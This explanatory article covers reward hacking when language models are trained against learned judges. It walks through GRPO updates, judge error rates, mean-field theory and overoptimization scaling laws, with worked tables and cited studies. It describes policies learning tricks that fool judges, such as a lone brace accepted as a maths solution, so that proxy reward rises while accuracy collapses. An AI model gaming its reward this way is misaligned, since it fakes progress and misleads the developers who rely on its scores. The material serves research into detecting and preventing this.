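# Reward hacking against learned judges, and how a judge's strength shapes the model it trains

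## How a model is trained against a judge

Reward hacking occurs when a system trained by reinforcement learning raises its score without getting better at the task the score is meant to measure. In reinforcement learning, the system tries something, receives a numerical score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Developers apply it to large language models late in training, after the models have learned to predict text and follow instructions. The model being trained is called the policy, and the score is called the reward. For a growing range of tasks, a second language model, the judge, reads the policy's answer and assigns the reward. Judges make mistakes, and a policy can learn to produce answers that the judge mistakenly scores highly.

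### Why a model does the grading

In mathematics and programming, a short program can often supply the reward by comparing the final answer with an answer key or by running the code against tests. Much of what people ask of a language model has no answer key or tests. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, gives summaries of long documents, open-ended research and value judgments as examples. People can grade such work, but they are slow and expensive. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, puts the price of one human preference judgment at about a dollar or more and one from a model at under a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human grades have high noise and low bias, and model grades the reverse. Noise tends to average out over thousands of answers, but bias is consistent,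 so a policy can learn it.

Judges come in three common forms. One is the reward model, a language model that developers have retrained to output a single number. They train it on pairs of answers, with the better one labeled, and fit scores $r$ so that the probability of preferring answer $i$ to answer $j$ is $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This probability depends only on the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it. The scale also has no built-in maximum.

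A prompted judge is an ordinary language model with grading instructions. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) shows the judge a maths problem and a solution, asks whether the final answer is correct, and converts how strongly the judge favours "Yes" over "No" into a score between 0 and 1. Kenton and colleagues instead sample the judge's verdict eight times and use the share of favourable verdicts as the reward, so six out of eight gives 0.75. Some prompted judges also see a reference answer and compare the solution with it. A judge without one has to solve the problem itself or go by how convincing the solution looks.

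The third form applies a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for the particular prompt. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compute the reward as

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. Negative weights mark things to avoid. Suppose a medical question carries weight 5 for naming the right drug, 3 for stating the dose and −2 for recommending a dangerous combination. An answer that names the drug, omits the dose and avoids the combination earns (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. If the judge carelessly ticks the dose as well, the same answer earns 1.0.

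### One training step

Many of the experiments on judges use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes several answers to one prompt, the judge scores them all, and GRPO compares each score with the others in the group. For example, the policy might write eight answers to a maths problem, with a reward of 1 for each answer the judge accepts by scoring it at 0.5 or above, and 0 for the rest. The second column shows each answer's mark under an answer key, which the training never uses.

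| Answer | Correct? | Judge's score | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.92 | accepted | 1 | +1.21 |
| B | yes | 0.81 | accepted | 1 | +1.21 |
| C | no | 0.74 | accepted | 1 | +1.21 |
| D | yes | 0.44 | rejected | 0 | −0.72 |
| E | no | 0.38 | rejected | 0 | −0.72 |
| F | no | 0.30 | rejected | 0 | −0.72 |
| G | no | 0.15 | rejected | 0 | −0.72 |
| H | no | 0.06 | rejected | 0 | −0.72 |

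The last column is the advantage, which measures how much better an answer did than its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the sample standard deviation is 0.518. An accepted answer gets a score of (1 − 0.375)/0.518 = 1.21, and a rejected one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.518 = −0.72. The update then makes every token (word or word fragment) of answers A, B and C more likely, in proportion to 1.21, and every token of D to H less likely, in proportion to 0.72. A clipping rule limits how far one update can move any token's probability. Then the policy writes new answers and the cycle repeats. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) uses 32 prompts per step, with eight answers each, and 300 steps per run, which makes 76,800 graded answers.

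Answer C is wrong and gets the same push as A. Answer D is right, and the update makes it rarer.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives each accepted answer a larger advantage when the judge accepts fewer answers in the group. Lyu and colleagues calculate that in a group of eight where the judge accepts a share $q$ of the answers, each accepted answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{7(1-q)/(8q)}$. If the judge accepts only one answer, that answer gets 2.47. If it accepts seven, each gets 0.35. A wrong answer that the judge accepts therefore affects the policy much more on a hard prompt, where few other answers earn a reward, than on an easy one. When all eight rewards are equal, every difference from the mean is zero, so the prompt contributes no learning signal.

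### Staying close to the starting policy

Nothing in the advantage formula stops the policy from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. The usual brake is a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from a fixed reference, normally the policy at the start of training:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

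The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the current policy $\pi$ to its probability under the reference policy, taken over answers $y$ sampled from $\pi$ for the prompt $x$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If a trick phrase appears in 1% of the reference policy's answers, and training raises that share to 50% and changes nothing else, the divergence is about 1.6 nats. If training raises the share to 100%, it is about 4.6 nats.

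The penalised reward is $r - \beta D_{\text{KL}}$, where $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. Lambert reports that most implementations of learning from human feedback still use some version of this as of 2026. GRPO as first published puts the penalty directly into the training objective, and *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04. In the simple formula, a coefficient of that size might deter little. Going from 1% to 100% use of the trick adds a penalty of 0.04 × 4.6, or about 0.18. If the judge always accepts the trick and otherwise accepts three answers in eight, the switch gains about 0.62 of reward. A larger $\beta$ would deter the switch, but would penalise real improvement at the same rate. Wang and Lyu and colleagues train with no KL penalty at all, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found no measurable benefit from one in its setup. KL divergence is still useful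 for measuring how much optimization a policy has undergone, since a count of steps depends on the learning rate.

### Counting the judge's mistakes

The proxy reward is the score that the training judge gives. The true reward is the quality that the designer wants, which researchers measure with an answer key, a stronger model or people. In the table, both average 0.375 because the judge accepts three answers and three are correct. The averages don't show that the three accepted answers are not the same as the three correct ones.

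The true-positive rate is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, here two out of three. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, here one out of five. Both rates depend on the threshold for acceptance. AUC, the area under the curve that plots one rate against the other as the threshold changes, measures the chance that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, regardless of the threshold. The table has fifteen such pairs, and the judge misorders only D and C, so the AUC is 14/15, or 0.93. Even with an AUC this high, one in three of the answers this judge rewards is wrong.

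The designer partly decides what counts as an error. If the designer wants sound reasoning, accepting a correct answer reached by faulty steps is also a false positive, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. They also separate random errors from systematic ones. A random error is unrelated to the answer's content, apart from whether it is correct, so the policy can do nothing to cause it. A systematic error depends on some property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. The policy can exploit the error if it can learn to produce the property that triggers a false positive. For example, some of the judges that Lyu and colleagues tested accept a lone opening brace as the solution to a maths problem.

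Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward by exploiting the judge's errors, or gaps in its instructions, without raising the true reward. An example of a gap is a rubric that awards points for covering many topics but has no criterion for false statements. A judge that applies this rubric without error will still give full marks to a long answer with mistakes in it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as true reward plus bias plus noise. They say hacking occurs when the average bias rises during training while the average true reward stays flat or falls. This definition is strict, because a run in which both terms rise does not count as hacking, even if most of the gain is bias.

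*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization, in nearly these words, as the stage of training in which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. It differs from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and worse on fresh examples of the same task, because the judge may score an overoptimized policy very highly on fresh prompts. Saturation is the point at which the proxy reward stops rising, at its maximum or below it. Onset is the training step at which hacking passes a stated threshold. Lyu and colleagues look for a five-point rise in the share of outputs that use a particular trick and fool the judge, whereas one of Wang's thresholds is reached when the false-positive rate has risen halfway from its starting value to 100%. These thresholds differ too much for the onset steps to be compared.

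### What "weak" means

A judge may be called weak because it grades a fixed set of outputs inaccurately. Mahmoud and colleagues had candidate judges grade the same answers and compared their verdicts with the majority verdict of three frontier models. Their weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while their strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% of both. Elsewhere, "weak" just means small, as measured by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Kenton and colleagues use it to mean a judge that is both smaller than the policy and less capable at the task itself.

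A judge's size doesn't predict its accuracy well. In the same comparison, GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the panel on 90% of medical criteria, while the nominally larger Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed on 62%, mostly because Qwen gave credit where the panel gave none. Size doesn't reliably predict capability either. One judge in Wang's experiments has 0.39 times as many parameters as the policy but solves about as many of the test problems.

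A fixed judge can become less capable relative to the policy as the policy improves. Kenton and colleagues' judge solved about 67% of the validation problems when given them to solve. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it. But a judge does not have to be able to solve a problem to grade an answer to it, particularly if it has the reference answer.

A judge's accuracy also depends on which policy's answers it is grading. Before any training against it, Wang's three-billion-parameter judge had an AUC of 0.84 on a smaller policy's answers and 0.81 on a larger one's. A judge that is accurate on ordinary answers may still accept odd ones. Lyu and colleagues compared two judges, and the one with 98% accuracy accepted the lone brace on 63% of problems, while the one with 93% accuracy accepted it on 13%. Here, "weak judge" without further qualification means one that often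 errs on the policy's outputs.

### Three curves

Three quantities are worth plotting against training steps: the proxy reward, the true reward, and the judge's accuracy on the answers that the policy is currently writing. For a judge that accepts or rejects, simple bookkeeping ties them together:

$$\text{share accepted} = p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p)\cdot \text{FPR}$$

Here $p$ is the share of the policy's answers that are correct, and TPR and FPR are the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates on those answers. The proxy reward can rise because the policy is right more often, the judge accepts more correct answers, or the judge accepts more wrong ones.

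If the proxy and true reward rise together and the judge's accuracy holds, the policy is improving. If the proxy rises while the true reward stays level and the judge's false-positive rate increases, the policy is hacking the judge. In overoptimization, the true reward often rises before it falls. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a run roughly like this, in which the score from a small judge rose sharply while test accuracy peaked early. A judge's accuracy can also fall simply because a better policy makes subtler mistakes, so a modest decline does not establish hacking on its own.

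Suppose that 40% of a policy's answers are correct, and that the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. The proxy reward, here the share of answers the judge accepts, starts at 0.48. Within a few dozen steps it climbs to 0.90 and levels off. One explanation is that every answer is now correct and the judge still rejects a tenth of them. Another is that still only 40% of the answers are correct, and the judge now accepts 90% of the wrong ones as well. A fast rise followed by a flat line in the proxy reward therefore shows that the judge accepts more answers, but not whether more of them are correct. The developer gets this curve automatically, but without an answer key, finding out which explanation is right takes extra work.

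## Theory of why a weak judge's reward rises fast and then flattens

The proxy reward is the share of answers that the judge accepts, $p\cdot\text{TPR} + (1-p)\cdot\text{FPR}$, where $p$ is the policy's accuracy. Suppose a policy gets 30% of its problems right, and a weak judge accepts 80% of correct answers and 45% of wrong ones. The reward starts at 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.45 = 0.555. Raising accuracy to 50% would lift it only to 0.625. If the policy instead learns to write wrong answers that the judge accepts 95% of the time, the reward rises to 0.905 while accuracy stays at 30%.

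The table repeats the calculation for a stricter judge, which accepts only 15% of ordinary wrong answers but falls for the same trick.

| Policy | Reward from weak judge (FPR 0.45) | Reward from stricter judge (FPR 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% correct, no trick | 0.555 | 0.345 |
| 50% correct, no trick | 0.625 | 0.475 |
| 100% correct | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 30% correct, trick in every wrong answer | 0.905 | 0.905 |

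Each extra point of accuracy adds TPR − FPR to the reward, which is 0.65 of a point under the stricter judge and 0.35 under the weak one. The stricter judge therefore rewards real progress more, but it also rewards the trick more (a gain of 0.56 against 0.35), because the reward started lower. A low average error rate is thus little protection if the policy can find a trick that the judge accepts 95% of the time. Both judges also reject a fifth of correct answers, so a policy that solves every problem scores 0.80, less than the policy that is usually wrong and uses the trick.

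The identity gives how much reward a policy can gain, but not how quickly it can learn to gain it. Tricks tend to be quick to learn because the same trick works on many prompts. If an opening phrase fools the judge on both algebra and geometry, algebra and geometry prompts both train the policy to use it. Learning to solve the problems tends to be slower because it requires many different skills.

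### Why the curve goes flat

Under GRPO, a group whose rewards are all equal gives the policy no learning signal. If the judge accepts a share $a$ of the answers to every prompt, the rewards in a group of eight are all equal with probability $a^8 + (1-a)^8$. That is about 1% of groups at the starting reward of 0.555, 45% at 0.905, and 92% at 0.99. The learning signal therefore disappears as the policy gets better at fooling the judge. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, filters out groups with equal rewards, as Gupta and Joshi note, but filtering can't create a signal when the judge accepts everything.

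Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two language models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task where an exact checker can supply the true reward. When they instead used a looser checker that also accepted wrong answers close enough to the right one, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50 of a 500-step run. From then on, almost every answer earned a reward, and accuracy stalled below the level the models reached with the exact checker.

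Exact ties are rarer with fractional scores. Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the advantages from scores between 0.97 and 0.99 as large as those from scores between 0 and 1. If the remaining score differences are mostly noise, the policy keeps changing without improving.

A flat curve can also mean that the policy has reached its real limit on the task. It now answers some prompts correctly every time and never answers the others correctly. An accurate judge therefore gives all the answers to a given prompt the same score, and the reward settles near the share of problems that the policy can solve. A hacked judge also accepts the wrong answers to the unsolved problems. In both cases, scores barely vary among answers to the same prompt, so the learning signal is close to zero.

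Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that the training log alone can't reliably show whether a judge is accepting wrong answers. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, means training on an automatic check of correctness.) Two tasks can have the same judge, prompts and starting policy even though the judge accepts only correct answers in one and some wrong answers in the other. Training doesn't use the true correctness of an answer, so with the same random draws the two runs produce identical logs, including every probability and gradient. An alarm computed from the log must therefore go off in both runs or in neither. The proof rules out alarms that work regardless of which answers are actually correct. A developer who knows something more about the task, such as that an empty answer can't be right, can do better.

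### Random errors slow learning down

Random errors, whose probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, affect training in a simple way. A correct answer earns TPR on average and a wrong one earns FPR. Write $J$ for the difference between them:

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR} = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$$

Here FNR is the false-negative rate, the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. Statisticians know $J$ as Youden's index. The average reward in a large group is $\text{FPR} + pJ$. Subtracting this average, as GRPO does, leaves

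$$\text{correct answers: } (1-p)J \qquad\qquad \text{wrong answers: } -pJ$$

A perfect judge has $J = 1$, so the average push is $1-p$ for correct answers and $-p$ for wrong ones. Random errors therefore multiply both by $J$. The false-positive rate matters only through $J$, because a bonus that every answer receives doesn't change any comparison.

GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong answers becomes $J/\sqrt{a(1-a)}$, where $a$ is again the share accepted. For the policy that is right 30% of the time, the gap is 2.18 with a perfect judge, 1.37 with the stricter judge and 0.70 with the weak one. The weak judge's signal is about a third as strong as the perfect judge's, but it still favors correct answers.

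Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, extend this reasoning to a whole training run. They group the possible answers to a prompt into a few recurring types of solution, some right and some wrong, and follow the average effect of many small GRPO updates. This is a mean-field analysis, meaning that it ignores the luck of individual samples. With one right type and one wrong type, accuracy on the prompt changes as

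$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,\bigl[p(1-p)\bigr]^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the judge's verdicts. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ fixes the direction. If $J$ is positive, accuracy climbs toward 100%, however noisy the judge. If $J$ is zero, there is no systematic change, and if $J$ is negative, accuracy falls toward zero. For positive $J$, noise changes the rate of learning and leaves its fate alone. A judge with $J = 0.5$ would need roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one.

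The squared factor makes learning slow when the policy is almost always wrong or almost always right. A policy that never solves a prompt can't start learning it. With a KL penalty, accuracy instead settles at a level that depends on $J$, so even random noise can affect where training ends up. If $J$ is positive, this level is above the reference policy's accuracy but below 100%.

To test the predictions, Rad and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write Python programs. They ran each program against unit tests to get a true verdict, then flipped the verdict at random with chosen probabilities. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt. The table gives averages over five runs each, after 1,410 training steps.

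| $J$ | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% |

The results fell in the predicted order, and a slightly negative $J$ was enough to destroy the model's ability to do the task. The conference version of the paper adds a test on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using PPO, an older algorithm that assigns credit token by token. Accuracy started at roughly 24% and ended at 63–64% when $J$ was positive, 21–22% when $J$ was near zero, and 1–3% when $J$ was negative.

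The claim that a noisy judge's policy eventually reaches the same endpoint is less secure than the claim about which direction it moves. The coding runs ended with the noisy judges' policies still well behind, so they don't show that those policies would have caught up. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* describes a follow-up that trained two smaller models on GSM8K with random errors in the reward and sampled more and more answers per prompt. The accuracy gap persisted, and the returns to extra computation diminished sharply. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to make up for a bad judge with more computation, but it isn't a clean test of the theory, because in the mean-field equation more answers per prompt reduce the random scatter around the policy's path without moving the policy further along it.

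The two studies also differ on which kind of error does more harm. False positives were worse in the coding test at $J = 0.3$, and false negatives were worse in the GSM8K one. The equation may explain the difference. For the two judges with $J = 0.3$ in the table, the gap $J/\sigma$ is larger under false negatives when the policy is right less than half the time, and larger under false positives when it is right more often. The coding model started far below half, and GSM8K is easier. Neither study tested this explanation.

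Models also differ in how much random noise they tolerate, which $J$ does not capture. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that flipped the rewards on a random subset of questions. With rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on a maths benchmark, against 76% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where $J$ averages 0.4 and the theory predicts slower learning, not collapse.

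### Why a positive J does not rule out hacking

The mean-field equation takes the judge's error rates as given. Rad and colleagues allow the rates to change over time, and the equation still gives the direction of learning at each moment, but it doesn't predict how the rates will change. When the policy can trigger an error, the policy itself changes them. In the opening example, the weak judge begins with $J = 0.35$. Once the policy has learned to get 95% of its wrong answers accepted, $J$ falls to 0.80 − 0.95 = −0.15.

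A small calculation shows how a run can get from one to the other. It assumes that 30% of the policy's answers are initially correct, 69% are ordinary wrong answers and 1% are wrong answers that contain the trick. The weak judge accepts 80%, 45% and 95% of them, respectively. The calculation multiplies each type's share by $e^{rt}$, where $r$ is its acceptance rate and $t$ is training time in arbitrary units, then rescales the shares to add up to one. Policy updates take this form if each one maximises reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from the previous policy.

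| Time | Correct | Ordinary wrong | Trick | Proxy reward | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 69% | 1% | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 68% | 27% | 5% | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 82% | 6% | 12% | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0.86 | −0.15 |
| 40 | 7% | 0% | 93% | 0.94 | −0.15 |

Accuracy rises to 82% and then falls to 7%, while the proxy reward rises throughout and gradually levels off. This is overoptimization, and researchers have fitted curves to the same rise and fall in larger experiments. Accuracy peaks when the average reward reaches 0.80, the rate at which the judge accepts correct answers. Correct answers score above average until then and become more common, but once the average passes 0.80 they score below it and the updates remove them. $J$ also passes through zero at the peak, so the mean-field equation predicts the direction of change correctly throughout. A developer who measured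 $J$ only at the start would have expected accuracy to improve steadily.

If the trick is still available, using the stricter judge raises peak accuracy to about 89% and makes the peak come earlier, but the run ends in the same place. Making the trick rarer only delays the takeover. A trick that starts at 1% of answers overtakes correct answers at about $t = 23$, and one that starts at one answer in ten thousand does so at about $t = 53$. A real run draws a finite number of samples, however, so a sufficiently rare trick might never come up. To change the ending, the designer has to bring the trick's acceptance rate below that of correct answers.

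The calculation assumes a trick that works equally well on every prompt, but real errors are more varied. Egashira and colleagues found a case in which the average error rate was misleading. They took the checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer and restricted it to one side, either too high or too low. The one-sided checker accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, yet the models trained on it did worse. They suggest that one-sided leniency pushes a policy toward consistent over- or underestimation.

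False positives can persist at a steady rate during training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports on models trained to write code against test suites that passed some buggy programs but kept $J$ above zero. Mean-field theory predicts that the share of false positives won't grow under these conditions and that wrong answers will eventually die out. The share didn't grow in any of three model families. It declined in one but stayed flat in the other two, even when training continued to twice its original length.

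The assumption of random errors also limits attempts to correct for a judge's mistakes. A developer who knows the two error rates could replace each reward $r$ with $(r - \text{FPR})/J$, which equals the true reward on average. GRPO's normalization would cancel this correction, because shifting and rescaling all the rewards leaves the advantages unchanged. Correction methods therefore act after normalization. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates a single pair of error rates from a small calibration set, and assumes that errors depend only on correctness and that $J$ is positive. If the policy is learning a trick that fools the judge, error rates measured in advance soon become inaccurate.

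In the calculation above, the trick wins because it scores higher than a correct answer. Moya and colleagues show that a trick can win without this advantage. They analyse a judge that accepts all correct answers and a fixed set of wrong ones, so that hacks and correct answers earn exactly the same. Let $h$ be the share of accepted answers that are hacks. If training follows the exact gradient of the acceptance rate, $h$ grows whenever

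$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + h\,\|s_H - s_G\|^2 > 0$$

where $s_H$, $s_G$ and $s_N$ are the gradients of the log-probability of a hack, a correct answer and a rejected answer. Each is the direction in which to move the model's parameters to make that kind of answer more likely.

The first term is positive if the parameter changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. This could happen if, for example, correct answers sound more confident than rejected ones and hacks sound more confident still. The second term is never negative and grows with $h$, so hacking can reinforce itself. In the simplest example, with one answer of each kind, the hack becomes more common relative to the correct answer whenever it is already the more common of the two.

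Accuracy can rise even as $h$ grows, because the policy may also be replacing rejected answers with correct ones. Accuracy falls when the loss from the shift toward hacks outweighs the gain from rising acceptance. In a small simulation, accuracy rose throughout when hacks initially made up 10% of accepted answers, rose and then fell when they made up 30%, and fell from the start when they made up 50%.

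Moya and colleagues then used GRPO to train a language model with half a billion parameters to rewrite strings of digits, with a checker that looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. They had first taught the model to produce correct, hacked and rejected answers in a ratio of 3:3:4. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. This shows how far apart the checker's reward and the true reward can get under GRPO, but it is little evidence of how often hacking happens elsewhere, because the set-up makes the hack unusually easy to find.

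The argument about identical logs also implies that no adjustment based only on the judge's verdicts, including a KL penalty, can guarantee fewer hacks without risking the loss of correct answers. Outside information can help a great deal. When the researchers supplied true labels for a quarter of the accepted answers and used them to push hacks down, accuracy reached 95.2%.

### An accurate judge can also teach slowly

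A judge that makes few errors might still be a poor choice. Benchmarks for reward models usually measure accuracy as the share of answer pairs that the model ranks correctly, which ignores how far apart the scores are. A judge could rank every pair correctly and still score everything the policy is likely to write between 0.500 and 0.501. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how such a judge affects training. Its central quantity is reward variance, the variance of the judge's scores over the policy's own answers to a prompt.

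Their main theorem gives a minimum training time. To raise the policy's expected reward by a fixed amount, whether the proxy or the true reward, training must run for at least a time proportional to

$$\bigl(\text{average reward variance at the start}\bigr)^{-1/3}$$

Shrinking the spread of the judge's scores by a factor of ten divides the variance by a hundred and raises this minimum by a factor of about 4.6. This happens because a language model turns its internal scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes the gradient of the expected reward shrink with the reward variance. The higher derivatives shrink too, so the gradient can't recover quickly. The parameters barely move, so the policy hardly changes and the true reward can't improve much.

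A further theorem shows that a judge that ranks every pair correctly can be arbitrarily slow to raise the true reward, while one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can raise it fast if it scores one very good answer much higher than everything else. Another theorem shows that a judge that works well for one starting policy can be very slow for another. If a policy almost never writes the only answer the judge scores highly, its answers get nearly constant scores.

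All three theorems assume exact gradients and vanishingly small steps. The two that compare judges also assume a policy with a separate parameter for every complete answer, so nothing learned about one answer carries over to a similar one. The objective is the raw expected score minus a KL penalty, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. With that division, shrinking all of a judge's score differences by the same factor leaves the advantages unchanged. In GRPO, low variance should therefore do the most harm when scores tie or when noise in the judge's scores swamps the real differences. Still, Razin and colleagues report that the theory's implications held for practical training methods, including GRPO.

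Their main experiments trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia with a simpler method, RLOO, and treated a strong reward model's scores as the true reward. The researchers compared five imperfect reward models with one that ranked all answers exactly as the strong model did but compressed the scores. The compressed judge had a reward variance of 0.11, against 0.31 to 0.63 for the others, and the true reward rose much more slowly under it than under less accurate judges. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on an imperfect judge raised the true reward more than training directly on the strong model, whose reward variance was 0.26.

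After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with a judge's reward variance and −0.28 with its ranking accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative sign partly reflects the inclusion of a judge built to be accurate and slow, so it shouldn't be taken as a general rule. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

With longer training, more accurate judges did better. Under the imperfect judges, the true reward levelled off sooner and could then decline. In a separate comparison of public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in proxy reward. But it was inaccurate, and this rise did not lead to a higher true reward. So a weak judge with widely spread scores may well produce a steep and misleading reward curve.

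The theorem also shows that saturation happens outside GRPO. Policy-gradient training on the raw reward slows down too once the judge accepts nearly every answer, because the reward variance becomes small. For a judge that accepts a share $a$ of the answers, the variance is $a(1-a)$, which falls from 0.25 at 50% acceptance to about 0.05 at 95% and 0.01 at 99%.

The theory implies that anyone choosing a judge should have each candidate score a sample of the policy's own answers, then check how well the scores track quality and how much they vary. They should repeat the check during training, because both properties depend on what the policy is writing.

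### Exploitable errors under group normalization

The mean-field equation accounts for GRPO's normalization but assumes that the judge's errors are random. Moya and colleagues allow errors to depend on the answer, but their theorems cover only plain gradient ascent with a fixed judge that never rejects a correct answer. They study GRPO only in experiments. In a survey of work up to September 2026, Gupta and Joshi call the lack of a theory of exploitable errors under group-relative training the largest gap in the field.

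Normalization could matter a good deal here because it gives extra weight to accepted answers on hard prompts. Suppose the policy solves a hard prompt 2% of the time, and the judge accepts 80% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. $J$ is a fairly high 0.7, yet 86% of the accepted answers are wrong. The largest upward pushes therefore come where the judge's approval is least reliable. If the errors are random, the pushes toward wrong answers are scattered, and the mean-field theory still predicts slow success. If the accepted wrong answers share a feature, the policy would learn it from these hard-prompt groups.

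The mean-field analysis also treats each prompt separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for all of them. A trick learned on a few hard prompts can therefore spread to easy ones that the policy was already solving. Current theory doesn't predict how many steps that would take or how accurate the policy would become before it happened.

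## Experiments in which a stronger model stands in for the truth

The theory predicts that a policy trained against an exploitable judge can improve for a while and then get worse. To check this with human graders on open-ended tasks, a researcher would need them to grade thousands of answers at many points in every run. A common and much cheaper design replaces the graders with a large model, called the gold model, which labels pairs of answers or scores single ones. Smaller judges learn from these labels or scores, policies train against the smaller judges, and the gold model grades the resulting policies.

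In these experiments, the scores of a stronger "gold" model count as the true reward, so any disagreement between a small judge and the gold model counts as the small judge's error. Researchers can then make the judge weaker or stronger by changing its size, the number of labels it learns from or the noise in those labels. The weakness of this design is that the gold model is also a judge and makes errors of its own.

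### The 2022 experiments

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, set the pattern for these experiments. Their gold model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the work on InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer it scored higher as better. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained judges of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters in most runs.

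They optimized the policy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other, best-of-n sampling, involves no training: the policy writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the judge picks its favorite. A larger $n$ puts more pressure on the judge, and a formula gives the KL divergence from the original policy:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives about 5.9 nats, and the best of 60,000 about 10.

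Under both methods the gold score rose and then fell while the judge's score went on rising. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fit the gain in gold score over the starting policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted numbers that can differ between judges and between the two methods, and this $\beta$ is not the strength of a KL penalty. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data only up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still fit when they extended the experiment to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement-learning curve can't be right at the start of training, because its slope is infinite at $d = 0$.

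They found no curve that fit the judge's own score well. At large distances, the score seemed to grow roughly in proportion to $d$, which grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. So these judges' scores, which have no maximum, did not level off early.

### Where the peak lies

The best-of-n curve has slope $\alpha - 2\beta d$. Setting this to zero puts the peak at $d^* = \alpha/2\beta$, with a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. The gain is back to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha - \beta - \beta\log d$, so

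$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*) = \beta d^*$$

and the gain disappears at $e$ times the peak distance, or about 2.7 times as far.

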